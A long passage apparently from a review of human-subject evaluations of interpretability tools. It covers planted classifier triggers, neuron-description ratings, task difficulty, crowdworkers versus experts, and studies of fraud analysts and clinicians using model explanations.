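Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and calling everything relevant gives 60%. Participants who saw concepts did far worse than either, so the explanations misled them. Many expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and consistently. But the highlighting often covered the whole animal, so participants could not separate its color from its shape or legs.

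Counterfactual images did not significantly beat the plain grid overall, but they made people 23 points better at discovering the color bias and 17 points worse at ruling out the background. Sixt and colleagues found that the background in the counterfactual images changed very slightly. Of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. A fault-finding task therefore needs to include some irrelevant attributes, because a study that asked only about real biases would have missed these false alarms.

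Planting a fault doesn't fully settle what the right answer is, because the model may use the planted cue only a little. The researchers checked this by changing one attribute at a time. Changing the legs flipped the classifier's label in 41.7% of images, changing the color in 7.1%, and changing the shape in 3.9%. Bending the animal, which the study counted as part of its irrelevant posture, flipped the label almost as often as changing the shape, in 3.6% of images. However, changing the shape shifted the output in a fairly consistent direction, while bending shifted it at random. A participant who called posture relevant would have had some justification, though the study counted that answer as wrong.

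Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted cruder faults in a classifier of everyday images. They manipulated some of its training data so that 12 triggers each produced an unrelated label. A smiley emoji pasted anywhere in a picture made the classifier label it "bullfrog", and a photograph that happened to contain a fork was often labelled "cicada". Other triggers were styles, such as the whole picture redrawn in the texture of jellybeans.

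The researchers then used nine methods to generate images that bring out each wrong label. Participants saw ten of these images at a time and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A different group of 100 people tested each method, and another group saw the images from all nine. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants picked the right trigger 49% of the time with the best method, far above guessing, but that no method reliably revealed the style triggers.

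Eight options make lucky guesses rare, but people shown an unrecognizable image still pick the option it resembles most, which may happen to be the right one. Casper and colleagues (2023) suspect that this happened with one method whose images looked essentially like noise. More participants would not help, because everyone sees the same images and options and is drawn to the same answer. With only 12 triggers, one such coincidence could raise a method's average by up to 7 percentage points.

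The 2024 competition invited new methods for the same 12 triggers, and one entry set a new record. It also included four secret triggers. The competitors, who were experts in the methods, had to name these without a list of options, by any means they liked. The five entries got 15 of 20 answers right, and two identified all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. A correct open answer is much stronger evidence than a correct choice from a list, because hardly anyone would name the right object by chance.

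But both entries that found all four triggers compared the manipulated classifier with a normal one. Someone looking for an unknown fault in a real model rarely has a clean copy for comparison. The competitors also knew there was something to find. Success on planted faults shows that a tool can point to something that influences the model, which most tasks don't establish. But a planted trigger is usually a strong, simple association, and Casper and colleagues warn that it may be much easier to find than a natural fault.

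The task also favors some tools over others. An attribution map can highlight a trigger only if the user already has an image that contains it. Casper and colleagues gave 16 attribution methods such images and compared their maps with the known location of the trigger. Even with this advantage, only one method consistently beat a program that simply marks edges. That method covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes.

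### Rating descriptions of features

The tasks described so far test what a tool does for the participant. When people rate descriptions of neurons or features, researchers instead use their judgments to test the descriptions. For example, raters say whether a photograph contains a lizard, and researchers use their answers to work out whether "lizard" accurately describes a neuron. The raters need not learn anything about the model.

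Researchers usually show raters the images that activate a neuron most and ask how well a description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, argue that this tests too little. If a neuron responds only to dogs, the description "animal" fits all of its top images, but it also fits images of cats and horses that don't activate the neuron. To notice this, researchers need ratings for images from the whole range of activations. Oikarinen and colleagues asked crowdworkers which images contain the thing described, and calculated the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activations. A correlation near 0 means that the description doesn't help predict when the neuron is active.

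Rating every image in the dataset would have cost about $600 for each pair of a neuron and a description, with three raters per image. A small random sample doesn't work well, because if 1% of images contain the concept, a sample of 90 has a 40% chance of including none of them. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image, to select mostly images likely to be informative. They then weighted the results to correct for this selection. This gave the same precision with about one-thirtieth as many images.

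The other problem is rater error. On concepts with known answers, crowdworkers were wrong 13% of the time, which matters a lot when a concept is rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images contain a lizard. A typical rater will mark 87 of them but also 1,287 of the others, so only 6% of the marked images contain a lizard. If two raters independently mark the same image, the probability that it contains a lizard rises to 31%, and with three it is 75%.

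Oikarinen and colleagues made this kind of calculation with Bayes' rule, which combines the raters' answers with an initial estimate of how likely the concept is. They tried two initial estimates: a flat 1% for every image, and SigLIP's estimate for each image. With SigLIP's estimates, the method reached the same precision as simpler methods, such as a majority vote, at about a fifth of the cost.

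Their final study tested five methods of describing neurons on 100 neurons from each of two networks, which gave 1,000 pairs of a neuron and a description. For each pair, two raters judged each of 90 images. At 0.4 cents per judgment, the whole study cost $720. Linear Explanations produced the best descriptions, with an average correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.16 for the runner-up.

SigLIP's part in this measurement makes the ranking less certain. When one rater marks an image and the other doesn't, the two answers cancel out and SigLIP's estimate decides. If their errors are independent, two raters with a 13% error rate disagree on about 23% of images. The winning method also uses SigLIP to create its descriptions, so the measure may favor it. With the flat 1% estimate, Linear Explanations still came first on both networks, but its lead over the next best method was only slightly larger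 than one standard error. (This treats the averages as independent. All the methods described the same neurons, so a comparison neuron by neuron might give a clearer answer.)

A high score means the description is accurate, at least for concepts that a crowdworker can recognize. Oikarinen and colleagues note that crowdworkers may favor simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge. The score also doesn't measure whether reading the description would help anyone predict a model's behavior, catch its mistakes or find a fault in it.

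### Items that are too hard or too easy

A task with right and wrong answers can fail to distinguish between tools if it is too hard or too easy. If everyone is guessing, participants score about 50% on a two-way choice whether their tool is good or bad, which is called a floor effect. If nearly everyone answers correctly, scores are close to 100% with either tool, which is called a ceiling effect. In both cases the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the tools are equally good.

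Averages can mask a floor effect on only some items. If a tool raises accuracy by 14 points on half the items, and the other half are impossible with or without it, the average gain is 7 points. In the 2021 occlusion study, accuracy was close to 50% for most units, so the gain of 7 points may have come largely from the remaining units.

Difficulty also affects how much a high score means. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units from nine image networks with a task like that of Borowski and colleagues, in which people pick which of two new photographs activates a unit more strongly. It first made the task as easy as possible by choosing the two photographs from the very top and bottom of the unit's activation range. With photographs as reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for all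 nine networks.

For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply at the first step up in difficulty, even though the strongly activating photograph still activated the unit more than about 99% of all images did. Accuracy fell further at the next levels. With synthetic reference images, it was close to 50% after the first step. The 80% accuracy therefore applies only to the most extreme images for a unit, and most images that a network processes are far less extreme.

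The harder version could be unfair if a unit responds to one thing at the top of its range and something else lower down, because the reference images would then be the wrong guide. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this in the 2023 data and found that activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top. This makes such a split less plausible, though a mixture of causes could still produce a smooth curve. If units do respond this way, it is also a problem for the tools, since people who study only the strongest examples would learn about only a small part of what the unit does.

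Researchers cannot simply correct for difficulty afterwards, because the units that people understood best on easy items were not necessarily the ones they understood best on hard items. A ranking of units from one difficulty level may not hold at another. It is safer to test several levels, or at least to check the difficulty in a pilot, as Fel and colleagues did for the MACO study.

Sixt and colleagues ran a separate study with 50 people for the same purpose. With only the sorted grid of images, 86% of the participants they kept recognized that the legs were relevant, but 49% recognized that color was. A better tool could clearly help with color, so the researchers went ahead with the main study. The legs left much less room for improvement. Everyone who saw counterfactual images in the main study got that question right, so no other tool could have done better.

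## Crowdworkers and machine-learning experts on the same task

An item's difficulty also depends on who answers it. Most participants in these studies are crowdworkers, while the intended users of interpretability tools are often specialists. Results from crowdworkers apply to specialists only if both groups respond to a tool similarly. A few studies have tested this by giving people with different knowledge the same task.

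### Knowledge of the method and knowledge of the subject

The word "expert" covers two kinds of people. A method expert knows machine learning or the tool itself, for instance how GradCAM computes a heatmap. A domain expert knows the subject of the decision, such as dog breeds or insurance fraud. A person can have either kind of expertise without the other. For example, a machine-learning researcher may be unable to tell a Gordon setter from a mountain dog.

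Papers sometimes don't distinguish machine-learning experts from domain experts. Nguyen and colleagues call the machine-learning researchers in their study domain experts, although the task was to judge labels for photographs of everyday things, which those researchers knew no better than anyone else.

The kind of knowledge that could help depends on the task. No profession deals with the activations of units inside a network, so only knowledge of the interpretability method could give someone an advantage in predicting them. Someone who knows birds, however, may not need an explanation to judge whether a bird is a lorikeet. A tool therefore has less room to raise domain experts' accuracy, but these experts may be better at noticing when its output is irrelevant or wrong.

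Crowdworkers and experts usually work in different circumstances too. Crowdworkers do short tasks at home for a fixed fee, while experts often come to a laboratory or take part because a colleague asked them to. If the experts do better, the reason may be a quiet room or personal instructions rather than their expertise.

### Experts and lay people in the laboratory

Borowski and colleagues tested experts and lay people under the same conditions. In their first experiment, ten people picked which of two photographs activates a unit strongly, and all ten were method experts. For a second experiment, they brought 23 people into the same laboratory. Ten were experts and the other 13 were lay people, although one table caption in the appendix labels the groups differently. Experts had to be familiar with CNNs, and most also knew about feature visualizations.

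The first author explained the task to each participant in person, telling lay people that a computer program had "favorite images" and that they should find another one. Everyone sat in a darkened room with their chin on a rest, and the screen showed the correct photograph after every answer. Apart from the simpler wording and a lower hourly rate (€10 instead of €15), the two groups had the same experience.

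Each person answered 160 main trials, 20 for each combination of reference image type (photographs or feature visualizations) and layout. The four layouts had one or nine strongly activating images, with or without weakly activating ones for contrast. Photographs worked better than feature visualizations in all four.

The researchers had expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.44), although a test on 23 people cannot show that they are equally good. The advantage of photographs over feature visualizations also did not differ significantly between experts and lay people (p = 0.53). This second test matters more for the choice of participants. Even if experts were better with both tools, lay people could still show which tool works better, unless one helped mainly experts and the other mainly lay people.

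Dividing the experts into subgroups showed no consistent pattern either. With feature visualizations, accuracy fell with expertise in the first experiment and rose with it in the second. Some subgroups contained only one person, so these trends probably mean nothing. Computational neuroscientists, who often know similar images from research on animals, did about as well as computer-vision researchers.

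Knowledge of CNNs might not help here because the task seems to depend on careful looking. Participants said they compared colors, edges, repeated patterns and small objects, which requires good eyesight and some patience but no knowledge of how a network works. Lay participants in particular said that the feedback after each trial helped them find new strategies. Borowski and colleagues concluded that later studies might not need experts and could use larger groups of lay people instead, but noted that moving from a laboratory to an online platform creates new problems.

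### The same task on Mechanical Turk

Zimmermann and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the laboratory study, tested the switch from laboratory participants to crowdworkers before relying on crowdworkers for the occlusion task. They repeated the comparison between photographs and feature visualizations with 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a sample size chosen by power analysis. Each person saw only one kind of reference image and answered nine main trials, one for each of nine units from the first laboratory experiment. Thirteen crowdworkers in each condition saw the same trials as one laboratory participant.

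| Experiment | Participants | Units | With photographs | With feature visualizations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, first | 10 experts | 45 | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% | 10 points |
| Laboratory, second (same layout) | 10 experts, 13 lay people | 80 | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% | 19 points |
| Mechanical Turk | 130 crowdworkers per condition | 9 | 84 ± 3% | 65 ± 3% | 19 points |

The crowdworkers were less accurate than the people in the laboratory, but photographs came out ahead again, and by a wide margin.

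The size of the difference is less consistent. Crowdworkers scored 8 points lower with photographs and 17 points lower with feature visualizations than participants in the first laboratory experiment. Compared with participants in the second laboratory experiment, they scored 7 points lower in both conditions, so the difference between conditions was 19 points for both groups. The second comparison therefore doesn't support the idea that crowdworkers cope especially badly with strange synthetic images, although the first might suggest it.

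Accuracy with feature visualizations fell from 82% in the first laboratory experiment to 72% in the second, but the lay people in the second are unlikely to be the reason. If the ten experts in that experiment had still scored 82%, the lay people would have needed to average about 64%, but Borowski and colleagues describe the two groups as performing equally well. More plausible reasons are that the second experiment used mostly different units and gave people fewer trials with each layout.

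Zimmermann and colleagues also compared crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk with the laboratory participants on the same nine units. The difference between photographs and feature visualizations was about twice as large for the crowdworkers. With only 90 answers per condition, the laboratory figure has a standard error of roughly 5 points, so chance could explain much of the doubling.

Knowledge is only one possible reason for the crowdworkers' lower accuracy. They had two practice trials and nine main trials, while each person in the first laboratory experiment had 45 main trials per condition. The laboratory participants also saw both kinds of reference image, and what they learned from one may have helped them with the other. The crowdworkers may also have put in less effort. With feature visualizations, they answered faster than the laboratory participants and seemed more confident, even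 though they were right less often.

The repetition confirms that crowdworkers do better with photographs than with feature visualizations. It had no condition without reference images, so it can't show how much either adds to what crowdworkers could do unaided.

### The researchers as participants

The only experts in the occlusion study were its two first authors, who scored 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, depending on the condition.

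The two authors had nearly every advantage a participant could have. They had designed the task, knew how the program placed the squares, and wanted to do well. They also saw the same photographs repeatedly. Before the trials, they went through all the photographs and marked which square covered more of the main object. They then did the trials without references, followed by those with feature visualizations and those with photographs as references (each author did these two in the opposite order), then those with mixed references, and finally those with blurred ones.

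This makes the experts' scores, which were far below 100%, a rough upper limit on what people can achieve with these materials. The experts did only slightly better than the crowdworkers, so most of the difficulty must come from the units and images.

We can't infer much about experts in general from their scores, because two people are a very small sample and, unlike most experts on CNNs, these two built the experiment they took part in. An expert who saw each photograph once might do no better than a crowdworker. The authors' lead of 1 to 6 points is also uncertain. They gave 360 answers per condition, so the difference from the crowd has a standard error of about 3 points if all answers are independent.

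The authors' scores are also not a clean comparison between tools, because the authors had already studied the same units with three other sets of references before they saw the blurred ones. Each crowdworker saw only one condition, so the crowdworkers' results don't have this problem.

### Experts and crowdworkers judging a classifier's labels

Nguyen and colleagues asked lay people and experts whether a classifier's label was right. The lay participants were 320 people from Prolific, of whom 161 judged everyday images and 159 judged dog breeds. The experts were 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. None of the experts was an author, and they judged only everyday images.

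The table includes two heatmaps not yet described. Extremal perturbation searches for the parts of the image that make the classifier most confident in its label. The salient-object map marks whatever stands out in the picture, without using the classifier. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between people in brackets.

| Explanation | Lay people, everyday images | Lay people, dog breeds | Experts, everyday images |
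|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% (8.3), 30 people | 61.7% (11.4), 35 people | not tested |
| GradCAM | 72.6% (8.1), 31 people | 60.6% (9.3), 30 people | 68.0% (8.7), 5 people |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% (6.9), 32 people | 56.7% (10.6), 31 people | not tested |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% (7.6), 34 people | 61.7% (10.9), 32 people | not tested |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% (5.9), 34 people | 57.2% (10.6), 31 people | 76.7% (3.0), 6 people |

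Experts did no better than lay people overall. The two groups scored almost the same with training images, and the experts scored 4.6 points lower with GradCAM. The standard error of the experts' average is about 4 points with five people, so this gap is not evidence that expertise hurts performance.

Among both crowdworkers and experts, people shown training images did better than people shown GradCAM. Experts with training images scored 78.4% on ordinary photographs, against 67.3% for experts with GradCAM. On adversarial photographs, which have tiny changes that make the classifier go wrong, the scores were 73.4% and 69.6%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training images are far more effective for experts, but the expert groups had only five and six people, so the size of the lead is very uncertain.

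Nguyen and colleagues recruited GradCAM users who knew attribution methods well and training-image users who knew nearest-neighbor algorithms well. This ensured that everyone understood their own tool, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways, which random assignment would have protected against.

More importantly, no expert worked without an explanation. The experts with training images were right 76.7% of the time, which may be because the images helped or because machine-learning researchers are good at judging labels anyway. For the same reason, the results don't show whether GradCAM helped the experts, distracted them or had no effect. Lay people without an explanation scored 72.4%, but their score can't serve as a baseline for the experts, because the comparison was meant to find out whether the two groups perform alike.

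The study also contains a small test of domain knowledge among the crowdworkers. Before each trial, participants said whether they knew the category the classifier had named. They said yes in 79% of trials with everyday images and 43% of trials with dogs. With all five groups pooled, accuracy on everyday images was 74.0% for known categories and 71.3% for unknown ones. On dogs, it was 59.3% for known breeds and 59.9% for unknown ones.

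People who said they knew a breed were no better at judging whether the label was right than people who didn't. One likely reason is that everyone saw a short definition and three example photographs of the category before each question, which gave both groups much of the same information. Having heard of a breed also takes far less knowledge than being an expert on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues note that a dog expert might do better, and that their study cannot show how useful the explanations would be to one.

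### Trivia players

In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) recruited people who knew the subject well to play Quizbowl, a trivia game in which a question appears word by word, with the hardest clues first. A player can interrupt at any point to answer. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one after interrupting loses five, so a good player answers early, but only when fairly sure.

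Each player had a computer program as a teammate, which updated its suggestions every four words. The game could show three aids:

- a list of the program's ten best guesses with their scores
- evidence, meaning passages from the most similar training documents
- highlights on the words in the question that mattered most for the top guess

The game randomly switched each aid on or off for each question, so every player saw several of the eight possible combinations, including one with no aids. Feng and Boyd-Graber recruited 40 Quizbowl enthusiasts and 40 novices from Mechanical Turk. After they removed people who had answered very few questions, 30 experts with 1,983 answers and 30 novices with 600 remained.

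Feng and Boyd-Graber then used a regression to separate the effect of each aid from the player's skill and the question's difficulty. Highlights helped experts most, while evidence helped novices most. Showing both together helped experts further, but not novices. They suggest that experts know when they can safely look away from the question and can judge whether a passage is relevant.

With the aids, novices also answered at about the same point as experts, instead of waiting much longer. But they were right less often than experts, so they trusted the program more than they should have. Experts were better at ignoring bad suggestions, though they sometimes ignored good ones as well. For example, the program correctly suggested Copernicus for a question about the author of a book with a preface called *Ad Lectorem*. The evidence stated that the preface to Copernicus's book was "not actually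 by him", and three experts gave a different answer.

A developer who tested these aids only on crowdworkers would have chosen evidence over highlights, which is the wrong choice for experts. But this reversal is not certain, because the novices' 600 answers amount to about 75 per combination of aids, which gives each accuracy figure a standard error of up to 6 points. The experts also competed against each other and could win prizes for finishing all the questions, while the novices played alone and mostly stopped after the required 20. Some of the difference between the groups may come from the pressure of competition and from practice with the aids.

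### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, avoided differences between groups by testing each participant on both familiar and unfamiliar material. They recruited 96 English speakers on Prolific and showed them a classifier's labels for handwritten digits. Some were the ordinary 0 to 9, and others were from the Kannada script of southern India, which the researchers assumed the participants could not read.

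Participants saw 21 items of each kind, 12 with a correct label and 9 with a wrong one. Each item came with three similar training images as an explanation. They rated how strongly they agreed that the label was correct and how helpful the explanation was. Before each half of the study, they saw a typical example of every digit, so they could at least compare shapes.

With Kannada digits, people found it harder to tell correct labels from wrong ones, took longer to decide, and rated the explanations' helpfulness differently. An English speaker knows that a handwritten 2 may have a loop at the bottom and that an 8 needs a closed loop at the top. Someone who has never learned Kannada can't tell which differences between two shapes matter, and three more examples may not make that clear.

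The same people judged both scripts, so differences in ability or effort between groups cannot explain the result. However, the Kannada digits may have been harder. Ford and Keane matched the two sets of images using a computed measure of similarity, but it may not capture what makes digits confusing to people. Testing Kannada readers would have helped to settle this, because they should have had much less trouble with those digits. The study shows that familiarity affects how well people judge labels, but not whether explanations help more when the subject is familiar, because every item came with an explanation.

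### Data scientists with different levels of experience

Knowledge of the method might matter more for tools whose output takes training to read. SHAP, for example, gives each input to a model a share of the credit for its output and displays the shares in several kinds of plot. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197, and found that even these professionals trusted interpretability tools such as SHAP too much and that few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

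Kaur later worked on *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), which compared expert and novice data scientists. Twelve experts and 11 novices received a model that predicted which Titanic passengers survived. They explored the data and the SHAP plots while thinking aloud, then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the model. They could use SHAP or any other method.

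The novices were right on 80.9% of the questions and the experts on 74.2%. The standard deviations were 16.4 and 17.3 points, so the 6.7-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points and is not good evidence that either group was better.

The interviews are more informative because they show that the two groups used the tool in opposite ways. Novices treated SHAP as the truth about the model, read each plot closely and returned to it before answering. Experts skimmed the plots, wrote their own code to check what they already suspected, and often set SHAP aside. Several blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model. Naqvi and colleagues think careful reading of the plots explains the novices' higher score. If they are right, a multiple-choice test can reward people for trusting a tool, even though that trust would hurt them whenever the tool is wrong.

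Experts preferred dense plots that let them draw their own conclusions, while novices found these cluttered and preferred simple bar charts. A designer who asked only novices would probably leave out the plots that experts find most useful.

Nearly all the participants had a graduate degree, so these novices were not lay people. The experts were young, as nobody in the study was older than 30. The researchers separated novices from experts by their scores on a test of AI knowledge. They chose the cutoff after seeing how the scores were distributed and corrected a few classifications after interviews.

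Finding real experts was difficult. The first call for participants, on public forums and LinkedIn, brought in 400 people with high test scores. In the interviews, the researchers found that most of them knew far less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded this round and recruited through university newsletters, professional groups and personal contacts. Self-ratings didn't help identify experts, because almost everyone rated their own knowledge highly. An online study that reports results from "experts" therefore needs better evidence of their expertise than a questionnaire.

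### When crowdworkers can stand in for experts

Crowdworkers can stand in for experts in the method when the screen shows everything needed for the answer and people can learn to read the tool's output in a few practice trials. Picking the strongly activating photograph is such a task, and experts, lay people and crowdworkers all did better at it with photographs than with feature visualizations. Although the ranking of the tools was the same, the crowdworkers' accuracy was lower. The difference between the tools also varied so much across experiments that an accuracy gain measured on crowdworkers is not a reliable estimate of the gain an expert would get.

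Crowdworkers cannot stand in for domain experts when knowledge of the subject affects the answer. Testing on crowdworkers may overstate a tool's usefulness because the tool gives them information that a specialist already has, or understate it because they can't judge whether the tool's evidence is relevant. Crowdworkers are also poor substitutes when people need training to read the tool's output, or when the question is how much professionals will trust it.

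If researchers don't know which case applies, they can give the same trials to a small group of experts, randomly assigned to conditions that include one without the tool. A dozen experts are too few to measure an accuracy gain of a few percentage points, but watching them work can show whether they ignore the tool or interpret it differently from crowdworkers.

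## Professionals using explanations in their own work

The trivia players and data scientists in those comparisons knew their subject, but they were not doing their jobs. When a fraud analyst decides whether to block a payment or a physician diagnoses a patient, some mistakes do much more harm than others, the most important cases may be rare, and the professional usually sees the model's advice with or without an explanation. Two application-grounded studies of the same three fraud analysts, one more realistic than the other, led to very different conclusions.

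### Fraud review with half the transactions fraudulent

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) studied the payment system of a large online retailer. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, gives each transaction a risk score. The system automatically approves transactions with low scores and declines those with high ones. Analysts review the transactions in between, where the model is least certain. The experiment used only these reviewed transactions.

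Three professional analysts approved or declined 1,300 past transactions in three stages. They first saw only the details of each transaction, then also its risk score, and finally also an explanation of the score. The explanation listed the six facts that had raised or lowered the score most, according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method made for decision trees.

| What the analysts saw | Transactions | Accuracy | Time per decision |
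|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 s |

The researchers selected the transactions so that half were fraudulent. With the score, the analysts were 15 seconds faster but barely more accurate than chance. Explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy.

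Jesus and colleagues write in their abstract that all three explanation methods improved accuracy over the score alone, but they report in their results that none of the improvements was statistically significant. SHAP had the largest gain, 8.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points if all answers are independent. The researchers had planned the sample size to detect differences of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

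### The same analysts at the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024. They worked with the same retailer and analysts but used transactions the analysts had not seen before. Several people worked on both studies.

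This time 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work. The analysts could also escalate a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they can in the live system. The study had seven conditions with 500 transactions each. Two new conditions replaced the real explanations with randomly chosen facts or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address. If these worked as well as real explanations, any benefit could not come from the content of the explanations.

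Percent dollar regret replaced accuracy as the main measure of correctness. It is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. The researchers set the costs after analyzing past sales and talking to the analysts. If a legitimate customer wants to spend $100, the researchers assume that the customer's future purchases are worth another $300, so the possible revenue is $400. If the analyst blocks the payment, there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases, for an expected loss of $50 + $30 = $80. Approving a fraudulent payment of $100 counts as a loss of $300, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. Regret is the sum of these losses divided by the possible revenue from all legitimate transactions.

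| What the analysts saw | Dollar regret | Time per decision | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% |
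| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% |
| Data, score and random facts | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% |

Dollar regret did not differ significantly between any two conditions, and the explanations did not significantly change accuracy. But Amarasinghe and colleagues found that analysts took about 16 seconds longer per decision with SHAP than with the score alone (p = 0.01) and about 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). Real explanations produced about the same results as random or irrelevant ones.

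The score made analysts 28 seconds faster, mostly because they escalated less often. The escalation rate fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, and each escalation counts as ten extra minutes, so the drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds.

How well LIME performed depends on the measure. Analysts with LIME had the highest accuracy but also the highest regret, because they blocked fewer legitimate customers but missed more fraud. At a fraud rate of 15%, approving every transaction would be correct 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts did in any condition.

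The analysts also reported more confidence with explanations, saying they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. Researchers who asked only how the analysts felt about the explanations would probably have recommended LIME.

### Why the conclusions differ

The two studies disagree less about explanations than it seems, because neither found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations over the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier study's gain as statistically significant, but it was not.

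The real conflict is over the score's effect, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by almost 6 in the second. The new measure cannot explain this difference, because both results are changes in accuracy. To see whether the fraud rate explains it, we can recalculate the second study's accuracy as if half the payments were fraudulent, by averaging the share of fraud caught and the share of legitimate payments approved.

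| What the analysts saw | First study | Second study, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62% | 65% |
| Data and score | 51% | 69% |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 65% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 64% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 64% |

Most rows differ by 3 to 7 points, but accuracy with the score alone differs by 18, which is probably too much to be chance. The analysts seem to have used the score differently in the two studies. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that people who expect little fraud may do badly when half the transactions are fraudulent. The artificial sample also made the scores misleading, since a medium score normally goes with a much lower risk than 50%. This could explain why analysts in the first study caught less fraud when they saw the score (25% instead of 36%), but not why they also blocked slightly more legitimate payments.

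The apparent benefit of explanations in the first study depends on the same 200 answers. If accuracy with the score alone had been close to 60%, there would have been no drop in accuracy for explanations to reverse.

The change of measure does explain another part of the new conclusion. In the second study, the score raised accuracy because analysts approved more legitimate payments, but they caught about the same share of fraud. Most dollar regret comes from missed fraud, so regret fell by only 0.6 points. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore conclude that the score made analysts faster without improving the decisions that matter to the retailer.

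The fraud rate is the most likely reason for the reversal, but the researchers changed several things at once, and the analysts had already taken part in the first study. Only an experiment that varied the fraud rate alone could show whether it caused the reversal.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Studies can sometimes recruit many domain experts. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants through an online survey. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital clinicians, participants viewed nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was present.

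Clinicians assessed the first two vignettes without advice from a model, and their accuracy on these, 73%, was the baseline. The next six came with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps explaining the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased ones. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

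| Model | Change from baseline, predictions alone | Change from baseline, predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the standard model, the heatmaps themselves added only 1.5 points, the difference between the two groups. The study is too small to show that this benefit is real. Even if all six vignettes with predictions had used the standard model and all answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.8 points. The true margin is larger because some of the predictions were biased.

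The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted features such as bone density instead of the lungs, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice. But accuracy recovered by only 2.3 points before rounding, which Healthcare Dive reports was not significant. The clinicians mostly erred by diagnosing conditions the patients did not have.

The baseline vignettes always came first, so practice could have affected the changes from baseline. Practice is much less of a problem for the comparison between predictions with and without heatmaps, because both groups went through the same sequence.

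### Explanations for melanoma diagnosis

Two more recent studies separate the effect of explanations from that of advice by testing the same dermatologists with both. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), a model's advice alone raised clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2% (95% confidence interval 63.8–68.7%) to 72.3% (70.2–74.3%). Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of melanomas and of harmless cases correctly recognized. Adding explanations brought no significant further gain among 116 participants (p = 0.34), so the study supports an accuracy benefit from the model's advice but not from its explanations.

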